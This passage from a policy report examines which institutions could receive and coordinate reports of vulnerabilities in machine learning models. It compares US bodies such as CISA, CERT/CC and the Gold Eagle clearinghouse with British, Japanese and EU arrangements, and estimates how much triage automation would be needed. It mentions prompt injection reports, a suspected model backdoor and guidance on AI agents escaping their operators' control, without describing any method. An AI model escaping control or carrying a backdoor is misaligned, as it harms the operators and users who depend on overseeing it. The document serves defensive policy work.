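| Trust among finders | Highest in software security, lower in AI research | Would take years to build | Mixed | Mixed |
| International reach | Widest | Could serve many countries | Follows the membership | About a dozen countries |
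| Cost | Training and some new staff | A new organisation, but shared specialists | Mostly paid by members | Already funded, but would need responders |

No single body does well on every point, but they complement each other. An existing coordinating team with machine learning specialists on its staff can receive reports and contact the makers. An institute can run tests for it when a case needs access to a closed model, and sector centres can send warnings to users. None of them can force an unwilling developer to act, so somebody also needs that power, which a regulator provided for medical devices.

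### Two earlier extensions of response work

Industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and power stations, posed some of the same problems for response teams as machine learning models do now. Operators kept the equipment for decades, and installing a patch could mean shutting down a plant. Many manufacturers had never received a vulnerability report.

The US Department of Homeland Security created ICS-CERT, a specialist team for industrial control systems, in 2009. Its analysts coordinated disclosure with manufacturers, visited sites after attacks and published advisories. When operators couldn't install a patch, the advisories told them how to reduce the risk, for example by disconnecting a controller from the internet. The team counted nine incident reports in 2009 and 198 in 2011. Publicity about Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably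 contributed to the increase, but operators also now had a specialist team to report to.

In 2017, after about eight years, the department merged ICS-CERT's work into its general cybersecurity centre, which became part of CISA the following year. CISA still publishes advisories on control systems. The department's approach suggests that a specialist team can be temporary, provided that the general team keeps the specialists and their contacts when it takes over. An important difference with machine learning is that a response team can't buy a copy of a closed commercial model to study in a laboratory, as ICS-CERT could with a controller.

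For medical devices, a regulator took on some of the work of handling vulnerabilities. In October 2014 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States, advised manufacturers to consider cybersecurity before selling a device. In July 2015 it told hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump because an intruder on the hospital's network could have made it deliver the wrong dose. A response team could have described the same vulnerability, but hospitals had particular reason to listen to the regulator responsible for the pump's safety.

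The FDA's December 2016 guidance on medical devices already in use encouraged manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure and to join an organisation that shared information about threats. A manufacturer that did so could avoid sending the FDA a separate report about a serious vulnerability if it told its customers within 30 days, dealt with the problem within 60, and nobody had died or suffered serious harm. The health sector's information-sharing centre, founded in 2010, gave hospitals and manufacturers a place to discuss such problems.

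Congress made much of this mandatory in a law that took effect in March 2023. Manufacturers seeking approval for a new connected device must have a plan for handling vulnerabilities, including coordinated disclosure, and list the device's software components. The change from advice to law took about eight and a half years.

The medical example is especially useful for machine learning because the FDA left the response teams and the sharing centre in place, and its rules gave manufacturers a reason to cooperate with both. A regulator for AI could likewise offer a lighter reporting duty to developers that warn affected companies promptly. The comparison is limited because the FDA already had decades of authority over medical devices, while no American regulator approves general-purpose models before sale. Eight years is also a long time in a field where developers replace their models several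 times a year.

### How the United States has divided the work

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 mostly extended existing arrangements. It called for NIST to include AI in the standards and equipment of response teams. It also called for changes to CISA's incident and vulnerability playbooks so that a government agency's head of information security would consult the agency's chief AI officer and CAISI on AI cases. The plan directed agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with companies through existing channels.

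Its main new body was to be an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026, Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that the centre was still the subject of a "pre-decisional memo". Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, had no launch date. He said officials were trying not to duplicate what private organisations already did, a concern IT-ISAC had also raised. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he said the administration wanted to get its relationship with the industry right. The centre does not appear to have launched publicly since.

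Attention then moved to ordinary software, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos had become so good at finding bugs that officials feared attackers would soon use similar ones. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning, confirm which reported bugs were real, and help prioritise repairs and distribute patches.

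The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse would use the government's existing powers and resources. The Treasury hosts it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that, at its launch, the government hadn't said who would run it day to day or how it would work with CISA's other programmes.

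Gold Eagle uses AI to handle software bugs and doesn't mainly deal with vulnerabilities in models. But it receives reports through VINCE, the same system CERT/CC uses for reports about AI. A prompt injection report from FLARE-AI may therefore have to wait for the same analysts as a large number of ordinary bug reports.

In August, Cybersecurity Dive asked security experts about the arrangement. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure company Luta Security, objected to the Treasury's role because bug finders and software makers had built decades of trust with CERT/CC and already worked with CISA. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA and go back to the system it already had. One reason for choosing the Treasury was that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but experience with a bug-finding model doesn't give a department contacts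 among software makers.

The experts saw more value in Gold Eagle's ability to tell organisations which patches to install first. Unlike a small software project, the government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting. Moussouris also pointed out that a large collection of unfixed vulnerabilities would attract thieves. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not storing reports by default, but a clearinghouse needs to keep reports to find duplicates.

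Companies may send few reports to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Dan Lorenc, who leads the security company Chainguard, expects most finders to go to a product's maker first and use the clearinghouse only for cases that need national coordination. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, former government security chief Shane Barney named industry participation as one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges. Industry has also launched several rival projects, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation and Athena from Chainguard.

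### The task force without CISA

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in the project. A month later it was still missing from public discussions of the task force, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026). Experts warned that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

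The agency had been losing influence for some time. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) described it as playing a secondary role in the response to Mythos and similar models. Response teams depend on people knowing whom to tell about threats, but an industry source said that staff cuts and doubts about the agency's future had made this less clear to companies.

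CISA has nevertheless stayed involved in practical work. It helped write the October guidance on AI agents that escape their operators' control, and it took part in the response to two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that OpenAI and its partners contacted the task force, the Office of the National Cyber Director, CISA and other governments about these flaws. A large company with lawyers and contacts in Washington may be able to deal with three American offices, but a university researcher who finds a flaw needs one place to report it.

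The United States thus has a standards agency writing guidance, a Treasury clearinghouse, a White House task force, a weakened cybersecurity agency and a university team that receives many of the reports. Each has a reasonable task, but none would obviously lead the response to an attack on a model that several industries use. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (December 2026), Leiserson asked Congress to "shore up our institutions" against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

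### Britain, Japan and the European Union

**Britain** keeps incident response and model testing in separate bodies. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, handles serious incidents and publishes advice, including David C's analysis of prompt injection. The AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests advanced models, largely with the developers' agreement. Both take part in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024 to bring them together with universities. Under this arrangement, responders have experts to call, and it is clear which body handles an attack. But the developers' agreement gives the institute weaker access to models than a legal right would, and some people abroad who find a flaw may hesitate to report it to part of an intelligence agency before it is fixed.

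Japan has put its AI specialists in the same agency as the people who receive vulnerability reports. Since 2004, the Information-technology Promotion Agency has received reports about software, and JPCERT/CC, an independent response team, has contacted the makers. When the government founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, it placed the institute's secretariat inside the agency. An analyst who receives a strange report about a model can therefore ask a colleague at the institute. In theory, this arrangement should help, but Japan has not yet shown publicly how the analysts and the institute would handle a real attack on a model together.

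**The European Union** gives its AI regulator the most power. The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model and require the developer to provide access to it. Reports of exploited product vulnerabilities, however, go to national response teams and ENISA. The response teams have contacts and experience that the AI Office lacks, but they don't have its access to models, so the two would need a fast way to exchange information during an attack. If a team in Portugal suspected that a model had a backdoor, the AI Office's powers would help little unless the office could examine the model within days and tell the team what it had found.

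The British and Japanese systems have closer working relationships than the American one, and the European Union's has stronger powers. A country without an institute or a large regulator would spend far less by sharing a specialist team abroad than by copying any of these systems.

### Who would do the work?

Every option needs analysts, and ordinary software already takes up most of their time. Dempsey and Grotto counted about 1,500 new vulnerabilities a month in the US national database in 2021, or 18,000 a year. In 2025 NIST processed nearly 42,000 and still fell behind. The response to the PHP flaws alone took two months. OpenAI said in October 2026 that these were among several significant flaws it was working to fix, and that it expected such findings to "increase sharply" within months.

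Bad reports also take up time, and the problem is worse for open-source projects than for large companies such as Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). One experienced finder said he could no longer see himself sending original research to programmes that didn't distinguish him from people with no credibility. If other skilled finders stop reporting, a team may learn less even if it receives more reports.

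CISA, the American agency best placed to help, has shrunk. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, reports that the agency has lost a third of its staff and that the White House proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than a thousand people have left, including experts in AI security. Andersen, by then the acting director, insisted that the agency was ready to lead. The June executive order also told the government to look for grants to support AI tools that find vulnerabilities and to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists, though new recruits will need time to learn the work.

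### Can automation absorb the load?

The Software Engineering Institute plans to use AI to analyse and rank reports that arrive in VINCE before they reach CERT/CC. Lorenc thinks worries about false reports are already a little outdated, because organisations have become much better at using models such as Mythos to separate real flaws from invented ones. Moussouris sees value in software that confirms reports and removes duplicates, but says CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts. Without them, reports could wait for weeks or months.

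A simple calculation shows how good the software would have to be. Suppose a team has five analysts who can each handle four reports a week, or 20 in total, and that the number arriving rises tenfold from 15 to 150. If software resolves a share *a* of them without human help, the team keeps up only when

150 × (1 − *a*) ≤ 20, so *a* ≥ 87%

If the software resolved 80 per cent of reports, 30 a week would remain and the backlog would grow by ten a week, reaching 520 after a year.

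Automation also helps more with checking reports than with fixing the flaws. Luta Security says AI produces reports faster than people can confirm and repair the flaws. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant found that, on average, attackers had an exploit seven days before a patch was available. Processing reports faster at CERT/CC doesn't shorten that gap if a volunteer still has to write the patch. Andersen told a security conference in August that the answer was "ruthless prioritization", according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

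Strict prioritization could put machine learning reports at a disadvantage, because they rarely come with a version number or a patch and can take far longer to confirm. An automated checker that tried each attack only a few times would reject many reports of attacks that succeed only occasionally. A ranking system trained on past software bugs might also give low priority to an unfamiliar attack on a model, even if thousands of products used that model.

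Such losses are hard to notice unless the team measures them. Moussouris wants Gold Eagle to establish a baseline now, so that people can later judge whether it helped. When CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of CVE data, experts similarly complained that it hadn't released its baseline figures, and also that it hadn't addressed problems with software identifiers, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026). A coordinating team could publish how long machine learning reports wait compared with ordinary ones, and have a specialist recheck a random sample of those that the software rejected.

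The team could also reserve one of its five analysts for machine learning. The other four could handle 16 ordinary reports a week, so the software would have to resolve 89 per cent of the 150 instead of 87. That is a small increase, and the reserved analyst would keep reports about models from waiting behind all the ordinary bugs.
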